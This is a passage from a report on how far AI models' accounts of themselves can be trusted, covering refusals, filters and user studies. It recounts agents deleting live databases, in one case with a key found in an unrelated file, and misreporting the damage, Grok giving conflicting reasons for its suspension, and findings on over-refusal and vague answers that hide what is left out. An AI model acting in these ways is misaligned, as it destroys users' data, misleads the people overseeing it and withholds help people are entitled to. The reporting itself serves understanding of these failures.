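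Gondil concludes that safety training gives models partial access to their own idea of what is harmful. The test can't confirm this because it didn't compare the models' predictions with anyone else's. A different model, or a person familiar with chatbots, might also predict that an assistant will explain how vaccines work and won't help with a bomb. Still, the results show that a current model's predictions of its own refusals can be useful, whether they come from introspection or from general knowledge of how assistants behave.

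### Predicting success

Users more often need to know whether a model can do a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, warning them that overestimating would lead to "a very costly mistake". The models then attempted the tasks, and every one had overestimated its success rate. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones, except in the Claude family.

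A second experiment put a price on overconfidence. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, which paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. If p is the chance of success, accepting a contract earns on average:

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = 2p − 1 dollars

A model should therefore accept a contract whenever p is above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. A model that estimated its chance of success at 80% on every task would accept every contract at an estimated profit of 60 cents each, but would break even. A model that correctly predicted which tasks it could do would decline the rest and average 50 cents per contract offered.

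GPT-4.1 behaved much like the overconfident model. It kept accepting almost as many contracts after seeing itself fail, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract. Its earnings rose because it had become more cautious, though it was hardly any better at telling which tasks it could do. No model lowered its average estimate to 50%, even when shown that it had failed half the time.

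Working on a task didn't reliably help either. In a third experiment, ten models tried to fix problems in real software and gave a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that reason at length were no better than the others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later ones may do better. The researchers also didn't test people on the same tasks, and people are often overconfident too.

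A model's estimates of its own success are more useful for comparing tasks than as probabilities. If an assistant gives itself a 95% chance of success on one task and 70% on another, the first is probably safer to hand over, but both figures are probably too high.

### The database that Replit's agent had "destroyed"

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was posting online about trying to build an app with an AI agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database during a "code freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

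Replit has a rollback feature that returns a project to an earlier state. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. He then found that rollback worked.

Replit's documentation would have been a better source. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide listed "any database changes" among the things a rollback would undo. The passage also described the effect on the user's "development environment", so a careful reader might still have wondered whether a rollback covered a live database, and trying one settled the question. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data, called this unacceptable and wrote that a user could restore a whole project with one click.

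Lemkin first concluded that the agent "hid and lied about it", as Gizmodo quotes him. The agent did delete the database, and its claim that the deletion was permanent was false, but that claim may have been a mistake rather than a lie. Lemkin didn't publish his full exchange with the agent, so nobody else could check whether it had access to the documentation. It may have given the usual answer about deleted databases, that they are hard to recover. Lemkin later told Fortune that all AIs "lie", and that if he had known this better he would have challenged the agent's claim and discovered that it was wrong. Challenging such claims is sensible whether they are lies or mistakes.

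### Why did X suspend Grok?

On 11 August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When the account came back, users asked Grok what had happened, and it replied that the suspension followed its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. It also accused Musk of "censoring me", according to AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025).

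Grok gave other users different answers. Futurism's *Grok Me This* quotes one that attributed posts that broke X's rules on hate speech to a glitch, and another that added "earlier incidents in July". The Daily Beast reports that when a user asked whether the suspension had happened, Grok replied that it hadn't and that such rumours were "likely misinformation".

Some news outlets treated these replies as information about the cause of the suspension. The Daily Beast's headline attributed it to hate speech. The Hill quoted Grok citing its own deleted posts as evidence that the comments on Gaza were responsible. Those posts were also self-reports, so they did not independently confirm the cause, though they may have seemed to.

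Musk dismissed the episode as "just a dumb error" and added that Grok did not know the reason. The second claim is easy to believe, because the decision happened in X's systems and Grok had no access to the reason unless somebody put it into Grok's instructions or something it could search. The first claim came from the owner of both companies, who had an interest in playing the matter down, and X gave no official explanation, so the explanation about Gaza could be true. Grok's repeating it was almost no evidence for it, since Grok would probably have produced some plausible explanation whatever the cause.

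### Apologies and confessions

A chatbot faces no consequences for admitting fault, and it will often do so on request. A confession that a user has demanded is therefore weak evidence that the model was at fault, because it would probably have confessed either way.

Replit's agent produced its confession under this kind of pressure. Tom's Hardware reports that "when pushed" it admitted to having "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment". Goedecke writes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin even asked it to write a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support team. The confession can be checked against a record of commands to see whether the agent ran one without permission, but no record could show that it "panicked", a word a human programmer might use after deleting a database.

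An episode in January 2026 showed how much a model's account of its own conduct can depend on the request. Grok had posted an apology for generating a sexualised image of two young girls and said that xAI was reviewing the matter. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reports that a user had asked for the apology and that xAI itself had issued no statement. Another user asked for a "defiant non-apology", and Grok posted a reply telling its critics to "Deal with it" (reproduced in 512 Pixels' *Grok Gleefully Makes Heinous Content*).

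Many outlets reported only Grok's apology. User Mag lists headlines announcing that Grok had apologised, and one from Reuters that began "Grok says safeguard lapses led to" the images. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) criticises reports that Grok was "fixing" its safeguards, and *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images* notes that neither X nor xAI had confirmed that any fix was coming. The larger problem was that a reader could have believed that someone responsible at the company had accepted blame and was working on a fix, when a user had only typed a request.

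People who work with software still find a model's confessions persuasive. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, titled his account *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had written that it "guessed instead of verifying" and had "violated every principle I was given".

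The agent could check some of this by comparing the command it had run with the safety rules in its instructions. But its statement that it had "guessed" is a claim about its reasons, made after Crane asked it to explain a disaster. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* includes more useful evidence from sources other than the agent. Crane reported that the agent had found a digital key in an unrelated file, and that Railway, the company hosting the data, let anyone with that key delete everything without confirmation. Railway later restored the data from its own disaster backups.

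## How does refusal training change what users can see?

"I can't help with that" is also a self-report, and often a misleading one, because the model may be able to help. A separate filter may even have produced the sentence, so a user would need to know which part of the product it came from to interpret it.

### How a model comes to refuse

Developers begin refusal training with a written policy. OpenAI sorts sensitive requests into categories such as illegal activity, erotic content and privacy, and specifies which replies are safe for each. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trains its models to follow such policies.

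In the first stage, the developers give an existing model a request, the relevant policy and an instruction to consult the policy before replying, and they record its reasoning and reply as a training example. Another model discards the examples with unsafe replies. The developers then train the new model on the rest, with the policy removed from the request, so that it learns to reason about the policy when the text isn't provided.

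The second stage is reinforcement learning. The new model writes replies to many more requests, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For OpenAI's o3 model, the score on a sensitive request depended on whether the model had correctly refused. Other developers use learning from human feedback, which makes refusals more likely when raters prefer them to replies such as bomb recipes.

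The written principles can cover much more than banned subjects. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and in a method it published in 2022, a model judges replies against written principles and its judgements replace some of the human ratings.

Refusal training mostly leaves the model's underlying knowledge in place. It makes the model likely to refuse requests that resemble the ones in training, rather than giving it explicit rules to consult, and developers can't fully control which resemblances the model picks up on. Yuan and colleagues describe o3 answering a technical question in one wording and refusing it in another, although both asked for the same information.

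### The layers outside the model

A company that builds an assistant on a model can add its own restrictions. A bank may instruct its assistant to discuss only banking, and the assistant will decline to suggest a recipe. The company can also run a filter, a separate program that checks the user's message, the model's reply, or both, and blocks or replaces what it flags.

The product can also switch models in the middle of a chat. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to one of its reasoning models. A user might notice a more careful tone and conclude that the model had changed its attitude, when a different model was writing the replies.

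All of these can lead to much the same sentence on the screen. Suppose an assistant replies "I can't help with that" to a harmless question, and the user asks for the same thing in other words:

| Why the assistant declined | What the second attempt would probably bring |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | Another failure, or a guess that changes from one attempt to the next |
| The product lacks a tool, such as web search | Another failure, although questions that don't need the tool get normal answers |
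| Training taught the model to avoid requests that look like this one | Often a normal answer, if the first wording happened to resemble a dangerous request |
| The company's instructions exclude the subject | Another refusal, perhaps with an offer to help with the company's own business |
| A filter blocked the exchange | The same stock message, or a normal answer if a single word had triggered the filter |

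A correct answer would suggest that the model had the knowledge all along, but every row of the table allows for a second refusal.

The reason a model gives for refusing can mislead users about what it is able to do. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes an 86-turn conversation in which a model readily evaluated companies and even fictional organisations. When Lee asked about the model's own provider, it replied that the function was "not available" or that it would need internal documents. A user could easily conclude that the model lacked a tool, though it had just done the same kind of evaluation for other companies. This was one person's chat with one model, so it can't show how common such replies are, and Lee doesn't claim to know what caused them.

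### Refusing harmless questions

A *false refusal* is a refusal of a harmless or answerable request. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traced many false refusals to the form of the training examples. A typical example pairs a harmful request with a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a reason. Kim and Kim trained four small open models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, and varied only how the refusals in the safety examples were written.

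After training on refusal examples in the usual form, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to blow up a balloon because this could "cause harm or damage". After training on the same examples without the stock phrase, it called blowing up a balloon a fun activity and gave instructions. On a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the first version gave full answers 39% of the time and the second 71%. That rate was 80% when the reasons in the examples also named the specific act that was wrong.

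Kim and Kim attribute this to the model learning to associate a stock phrase, repeated across many examples, with surface features of the requests, such as the words "blow up". When they moved the phrase from the beginning of each example to the end, the model gave full answers 60% of the time. Leaving the phrase out made the model slightly less safe on one of two sets of harmful requests, where it complied 6% of the time instead of 2%.

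These changes in behaviour had little to do with ability. The versions trained with the phrase alone, the reason alone or both averaged between 53% and 54% on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. But a user would have thought the phrase-only version much less capable than the reason-only version, at least on questions containing an alarming word.

False refusals also depend on the topic. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 open models three harmless labelling tasks. On average, the models refused 1.4% of the time when asked whether one sentence followed from another, 5.6% when asked to rate how polite a text was, and 14.7% when asked to rate how offensive it was. The averages hide large differences between models:

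| | Refused to rate politeness | Refused to rate offensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 11.9% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.7% | 13.2% |

Newer models in the Llama and Qwen families refused far less often than older ones, but newer models in Google's Gemma family refused more often.

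In these tests, the prompt also told the model to answer as a particular kind of person. For some models, the persona affected refusals much less than the task did. Llama 2 13B refused to rate about 75% of the texts for offensiveness without a persona and 87% with one. For other models, the persona accounted for nearly all the refusals. Qwen1.5 32B refused none without a persona and 17% with one, and Gemma 2 9B went from almost none to 13%. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suggest that earlier research overestimated the effect of personas. This fits the results for the newest Llama and Qwen models but not for Gemma 2.

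Across models and tasks, models refused an average of 14.7% of the time when playing a Black person, 12.3% when playing a white person and 4.2% when playing an able-bodied person. Because the model, rather than the user, had the persona, these figures don't measure whether assistants refuse Black users more often than others.

All 16 models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, so their rates are weak evidence about the leading assistants of 2026. Newer research shows that the problem persists, but it has limits too. Kim and Kim's study, published in September 2026, also used models from 2024. In Gondil's April 2026 tests, newer models' refusals still depended on wording, but some of the requests were dangerous, so the tests don't give a rate of false refusals.

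### Answers with something left out

Since 2025, OpenAI has tried to replace many outright refusals with partial answers. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for a Fourth of July party, doing a school project or building explosives. If a model can only answer in full or refuse, its response depends on a guess about the user's purpose.

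*Safe-completion* training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, judges the reply instead of guessing at the person's intentions. The examples in the first stage teach the model to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. In the second stage, graders score each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, *h*, and for safety, *s*, and the reward is the product of the two:

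reward = h × s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detailed answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and its reward is 0.1. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is also 0.1. A general overview scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.6 and training favours it.

To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Human reviewers compared their replies to requests about illegal activity. They judged 87% of the refusal model's replies and 90% of the safe-completion model's replies to be safe. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Yuan and colleagues work for OpenAI, which uses the method, but the reviewers did not know which model produced each reply, and they applied their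 own idea of safety instead of OpenAI's policy.

A partial answer can be harder for users to recognise than a refusal. OpenAI's policy allows a model to answer a question about car thieves' most effective tactics, but only with a broad overview of commonly known methods. A crime novelist who gets that overview may conclude that the model has only basic knowledge of the subject. If the model had refused, the novelist would at least know that it was withholding something.

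Whether the model announces the omission therefore matters. In Yuan and colleagues' own example, GPT-5 first lists the details it won't provide, then suggests safer sources of help. The helpfulness score also gives credit for "transparent, well-reasoned refusals". But the description of the middle option, general guidance, doesn't require the model to mention that anything is missing, and the researchers did not measure how often it does. GPT-5.2's frequent partial refusals in Gondil's tests suggest that disclosing such omissions matters in practice.

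Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules on the subject. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to follow instructions except in categories that "require refusal or safe completion". The honesty rules in that version also barred models, by default, from misleading users by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, organises the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

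Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be open about not helping, and it is dishonest for Claude to present a deliberately weakened answer as a full one. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons, so a user may learn that something is missing without learning whether a safety rule or a company's instruction is responsible.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. A model can still fall short of them in a particular chat, and the user has no full answer to compare with the one the model gave.

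### Refusals on Chinese politics

In Chinese assistants, several of these layers can work on the same subject. Since August 2023, rules for public AI services in China have banned content that incites subversion of the state, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before launch, and the internet regulator checks their compliance. CEIAS, an Asia research institute, reports that 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed the mandatory registration by November 2025.

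Some of the resulting censorship happens outside the model. Intelligibberish's blog post *The Invisible Censor* (2026) describes asking DeepSeek about Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison. An answer begins to appear, then vanishes mid-sentence and is replaced by "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." This happens when a filter acts after the model has started to write. The stock message suggests that the model has no answer, even though the user has just seen part of one. If the filter had acted a few seconds sooner, the same message would have looked like an ordinary refusal by the model.

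The model itself can also avoid a subject. Two political scientists, Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They wrote the questions in June 2023, using events and people that the Chinese government had censored online, reports by Human Rights Watch and blocked Wikipedia pages. They put the questions to most models in 100 separate conversations, through an interface for software (an API) instead of the consumer apps. These are the results for questions in Chinese:

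| | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

Pan and Xu didn't use DeepSeek's app, so it can't have caused these refusals. But a company can also filter its API, so the figures alone don't prove that the refusals came from the model's weights. Lin's account of DeepSeek-R1 suggests that some did.

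The inaccurate answers are harder for users to notice than the refusals. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to mention that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. Some answers disputed the question. One model replied that no official information in China described Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Other answers avoided the point. When asked about internet censorship, one model omitted the Great Firewall and wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". One model invented a biography in which Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

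A reader who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to suspect censorship from that last answer. It is also not certain that censorship was the cause. Models make things up when their training data contains little about a subject, and the GPT models gave completely inaccurate answers 6% to 10% of the time. DeepSeek's 22% is more than twice that, but some of its errors may be ordinary hallucinations. BaiChuan's 8% may make it look better than it was, since a model that refuses most of the questions has fewer chances to get one wrong.

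The refusal figures have a similar weakness. Pan and Xu counted short replies containing phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not know" as refusals. Human and AI checkers agreed with this method more than 90% of the time about whether a reply was a non-answer. But the method doesn't distinguish a model that lacks information from one that has learned to withhold it.

Pan and Xu therefore looked for explanations other than direct censorship of the models. One is that decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese text that models learn from. If that were the main cause, the models should do much better in English. All the models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models might also have been weaker or more cautious in general, but on 30 less sensitive questions, about matters that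 the government lets people discuss, they refused far less often and the gap with the American models was much smaller.

The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the rules took effect, and it refused much less often than the other Chinese models. The timing may explain the difference, but so may the model's academic origins. Pan and Xu reasonably conclude that regulation may be an important cause but that their comparison can't prove it.

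Refusals sometimes extend to subjects that have little to do with politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suggest it may have done so because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. A tourist would have had no way to guess this, and might have concluded that the assistant was bad at planning trips.

The apps can be more restrictive than the API tests suggest. In manual checks, Pan and Xu found that certain questions to Baidu's Ernie Bot prompted a suggestion to change the subject. The earlier conversation then disappeared from the chat history, so the user could no longer see what the assistant had written.

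Political influence can also reach a model without producing any refusals. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state-coordinated media in a widely used collection of training text. GPT-4o and several Claude models were among those that could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media, at rates between 3% and nearly 10%. This shows that the models were trained on the material, but not that their answers reflect its views. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, compared how often models refused to write critical flyers and poems about different countries. It suggests that many major models may be passing on some governments' restrictions on criticism to products built on them. A user who tests an assistant's openness on one country's politics may therefore misjudge how it handles another's.

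### Capabilities the public doesn't see

The hidden knowledge described so far is in models that users can talk to. AI companies also withhold some abilities, and some whole models, from the public.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement reporting that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, these weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

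These safeguards will make the public models a poor guide to what AI can do in this field. Someone might ask an assistant to look for a flaw in a common encryption method, get a refusal or a textbook summary, and decide that AI is no threat to encryption, which the statement shows would be a mistake.

A company can also offer different users different capabilities under the same product name. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. Under that plan, a tester and a member of the public could honestly disagree about what Astra can do.

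The largest gap is between released and unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and people inside a company may exaggerate the power of its technology. But one public result supports their claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

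According to Mills, many employees no longer believe that these models can be safely released, and part of the debate is about whether to keep future models internal permanently. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. If the companies keep their best models to themselves, people who judge AI by the assistants they can use will increasingly underestimate it.

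## What do users conclude when a model refuses?

Most users of chat assistants encounter refusals. They might conclude that the model doesn't know the answer, is careful about what it asserts, is hiding something, or is safe. Researchers have mostly measured how much people like refusals. Those measurements are only indirect evidence of what people believe, since someone can find a refusal annoying and still think it was right.

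### How much people dislike refusals

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of denial, first for requests a model can't fulfil and then for requests its makers' policies forbid. Participants found brief denials without a reason more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked denials that diverted them to something else.

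The stated reason for a refusal also seems to affect how users rate it. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 votes on pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, and many of the rest were ties. *Technical refusals*, in which a model says it lacks the information or the ability, won 16%. *Ethical refusals*, which rest on law, safety or propriety, won 8%, and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary reply.

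Pasch suggests that people take an ethical refusal as a judgement on themselves. But ethical refusals and admissions of inability also answer different requests. A model that admits it can't look up today's gold price may be compared with one that made up a price, and some voters will rightly prefer the admission. Many of the ethical refusals were also probably false refusals. An automatic moderation filter had flagged only 30% of the requests behind them, and the rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won slightly more often when the filter had flagged the request (11% of comparisons) than when it hadn't (7%).

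Voting takes no effort, so it also helps to look at what people do after a refusal. Comparing users who got refusals with users who didn't would be misleading, because risky requests tend to come from people who were less likely to continue anyway. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoided this problem by using the randomness in models' outputs. In logs of real chats, the same model sometimes refused a request and sometimes answered an almost identical one, so Kireyev could compare what the two users did next.

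The logs gave precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. For one open model, Koala-13B, the raw gap of 21 points shrank to 3 after the adjustment. Some of the people who stayed were trying again. In one set of GPT-3.5 chats, 78% of the written messages that followed a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further.

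### A doubtful answer or none

The alternative to a refusal is often a wrong answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how people rate the two when both turn up in the same session. In February 2026, they showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true and a false answer to every question in advance, and the screen displayed them as if a model were typing. The participants were in five groups:

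| Group | Refusals | True answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Rare refusals, without a reason | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Rare refusals, with a reason | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Frequent refusals, without a reason | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Frequent refusals, with a reason | 4 | 7 | 7 |

On a five-point scale, participants were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. True answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones, and true and false answers together averaged about 1.9 points higher than refusals. Participants also rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones, so they had some sense that the false answers were wrong.

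Participants preferred a doubtful answer to none, which doesn't show that people knowingly prefer falsehoods. The average accuracy rating was 3.5, which puts false answers at roughly 3.1, near the middle of the scale. Participants also hadn't asked the questions themselves and would suffer nothing from a wrong answer. The researchers asked how satisfied they were "with the AI's answer", and that wording is likely to get a low score when there is no answer. Still, a company that trained a model on ratings like these would be rewarding it for guessing.

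Users were more satisfied with rare refusals when the model gave a reason. Satisfaction was 1.23 when the model wrote only that it was unable to answer, and 1.91 when it added that it had found too little relevant information or conflicting information. For frequent refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for refusing too often. Repetition may partly explain the smaller rise, because people in the frequent group saw each of the two stock reasons twice.

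The researchers themselves had assigned those reasons to questions, and no model had searched for anything. Even a false explanation can therefore make a refusal more welcome, much as an invented account of a mistake can satisfy someone who asks a chatbot what went wrong.

### Does refusing make a model look careful?

People who notice that a model sometimes declines to answer might reasonably trust its remaining answers more. Suppose a model would get nine of 18 questions right. If it declines to answer four of the nine it would have got wrong, the share of its answers that are right rises from 50% to 64% (nine of 14).

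Nahar and colleagues found that participants rated the answers of systems that sometimes refused as no more accurate or confident than those of a system that always answered. Participants did rate refusals as less confident than either kind of answer. They seem to have taken a refusal as a sign of doubt about that one question, without drawing any conclusion about the system's other answers.

They were right about this system, because refusals had replaced true and false answers equally, leaving half the remaining answers wrong in every group. The experiment shows that refusals alone don't make a model's other answers seem more reliable. It can't show whether people would notice if refusals did remove a model's mistakes. Testing that would require a system that declines the questions it is likely to get wrong.

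Refusals also left people's opinion of the whole system largely unchanged. After the 18 questions, participants rated it on 13 items, including whether it was competent, trustworthy and useful, and the five groups' average scores did not differ significantly. Satisfaction averaged over all 18 replies was slightly lower with rare, explained refusals (3.21) than with no refusals (3.38), which is about the drop one would expect if two of the replies scored low and the rest scored as usual.

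These averages combine people who reacted differently depending on their *need for cognitive closure*, a psychologists' term for how much someone wants definite answers and dislikes ambiguity. The researchers measured it before the experiment with six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Participants who scored one standard deviation above the mean rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the refusing ones. Those with average or low scores showed no clear preference.

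People with a high need for closure were the most drawn to a model that always answers, but they didn't dislike each refusal more than others did. The gap in satisfaction between answers and refusals was almost the same whatever their score. They were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. The difference in rated accuracy between the two was 0.72 points for them, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need for closure.

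### The refusal people liked best

All the refusals in that experiment were about missing or conflicting information. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied refusals of requests that might be harmful. They had 480 Americans rate eight replies each. Participants played roles that gave them either a harmless or a malicious motive for asking a neutral question. For example, a participant might play an IT specialist or someone planning a break-in, and ask how companies prevent network intrusions.

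GPT-4o had written five kinds of reply to each question. Besides a full answer, there was a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, and a *redirection*, which declined but offered related information. The fifth kind, *partial compliance*, was a deliberately vague answer that gave general information and no usable detail. These are the average ratings implied by the paper's estimates, on scales from 1 to 7:

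| | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Vague partial answer | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

People liked the vague answer by far the best of the four forms of refusal, probably because it gave them something on their topic and didn't openly refuse. The instructions for writing these replies prohibited saying that the model was refusing or limiting its answer. Zheng and colleagues call the result "an illusion of compliance" and compare it to the politeness people use to avoid an awkward refusal.

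The experiment can't separate these two reasons. Separating them would take a sixth kind of reply, with the same general information plus an admission that the model was leaving out the details. If people liked it as much as the vague answer, a developer could get the same goodwill without concealing the omission. Redirections come closest, since they openly declined and then offered something else. They did far worse, but what they offered was also further from the question.

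Participants noticed that the vague answers were less complete. They rated the vague answers 1.34 points lower than full answers for how far the chatbot had complied, and flat refusals 4.18 points lower. But they may not have known the model was holding back, since a model that knows little about the subject can give the same kind of thin reply.

The transparency ratings are the most worrying of these results. When asked how transparent each reply seemed "in its decision-making about what to disclose", people scored the vague answer at least as high as the refusal that gave its reasons, even though the vague answer disclosed nothing about that decision. Users' ratings are therefore a poor test of whether a model is open about what it leaves out. The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2025 seldom gave vague answers of this kind to malicious requests, but OpenAI's safe completions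 now include similar general guidance.

### The response and the motive

Zheng and colleagues found that the kind of reply accounted for 21.9% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the requester's motive accounted for 0.04%, even though it would make sense to judge a refusal by whether the request deserved one. They conclude that what models do strongly shapes what users believe models should do, far more than the user's intent does.

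The figure for motive understates its importance, because motive had opposite effects on different replies. According to the paper's more detailed estimates, a malicious motive made full answers seem about 0.3 points less appropriate and refusals about 0.45 points more appropriate on average, so the two effects nearly cancelled out across all replies. A fairer measure is whether the reply suited the motive, with a full answer for a harmless purpose and some form of refusal for a malicious one. This accounted for 1.3% of the variation. Motive had the largest effect on flat refusals, which people found about 1.1 points more appropriate when the motive was malicious.

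The kind of reply still mattered much more than the motive, perhaps because a full answer to the questions would do little damage whoever was asking. They included "How do vaccines work?" and a request for classic jokes, and the researchers had checked that none of the replies contained anything harmful. People might care much more about motive if the question were how to make a poison.

The ratings also don't quite show that people changed their standards to match the model. Participants were judging individual replies, and someone who had always thought that chatbots should answer such questions would also rate the full answers highest. To show that a model's behavior changes people's standards, researchers would have to have one group use a model that often refuses and another use one that seldom does, then ask both groups about the same new request.

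### Incompetence, dishonesty or safety

None of these studies directly asked whether people think a refusing model *could* have answered. Nahar and colleagues came closest when they asked participants, at the end of their experiment, whether they see it as "a sign of failure" when AI systems refuse. But the question was about AI systems in general, and the researchers averaged the responses with five other items, on matters such as frustration and disengagement. They also included the ratings of competence in a 13-item average.

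Someone who repeats a request after a refusal probably thinks the model can fulfil it, and Kireyev found many people doing this in one set of chats. Those who left may have thought it couldn't, or may have lost patience. A proper test could measure people's beliefs about the model before and after an exchange, as Vafa and his co-authors did, but show them a refusal instead of a right or wrong answer. Researchers could then compare the change in belief with what the model can do under a suitable prompt.

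Suspicions of dishonesty are no better studied. A low score for transparency may mean that people think a model is hiding something, or only that it didn't explain itself. Flat refusals got the lowest scores, even though they make it clear that the user isn't getting an answer. Nahar and colleagues also left out polarising subjects such as politics and religion, where users have most reason to suspect that a company has told its model not to answer. People may draw quite different conclusions when a model refuses to compare two presidents than when it refuses to say how many planets there are.

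None of the studies here tests whether people who see a model refuse conclude that it is safe. Pasch considered whether ethical refusals make a model seem more trustworthy, in which case people should mind them less than technical ones, but voters minded them more. Still, a voter can pick the more useful reply and believe that the other model is safer. Ratings of ethical appropriateness don't show whether people think a model is safe either, because they apply to a single reply and not to how the model would behave elsewhere.

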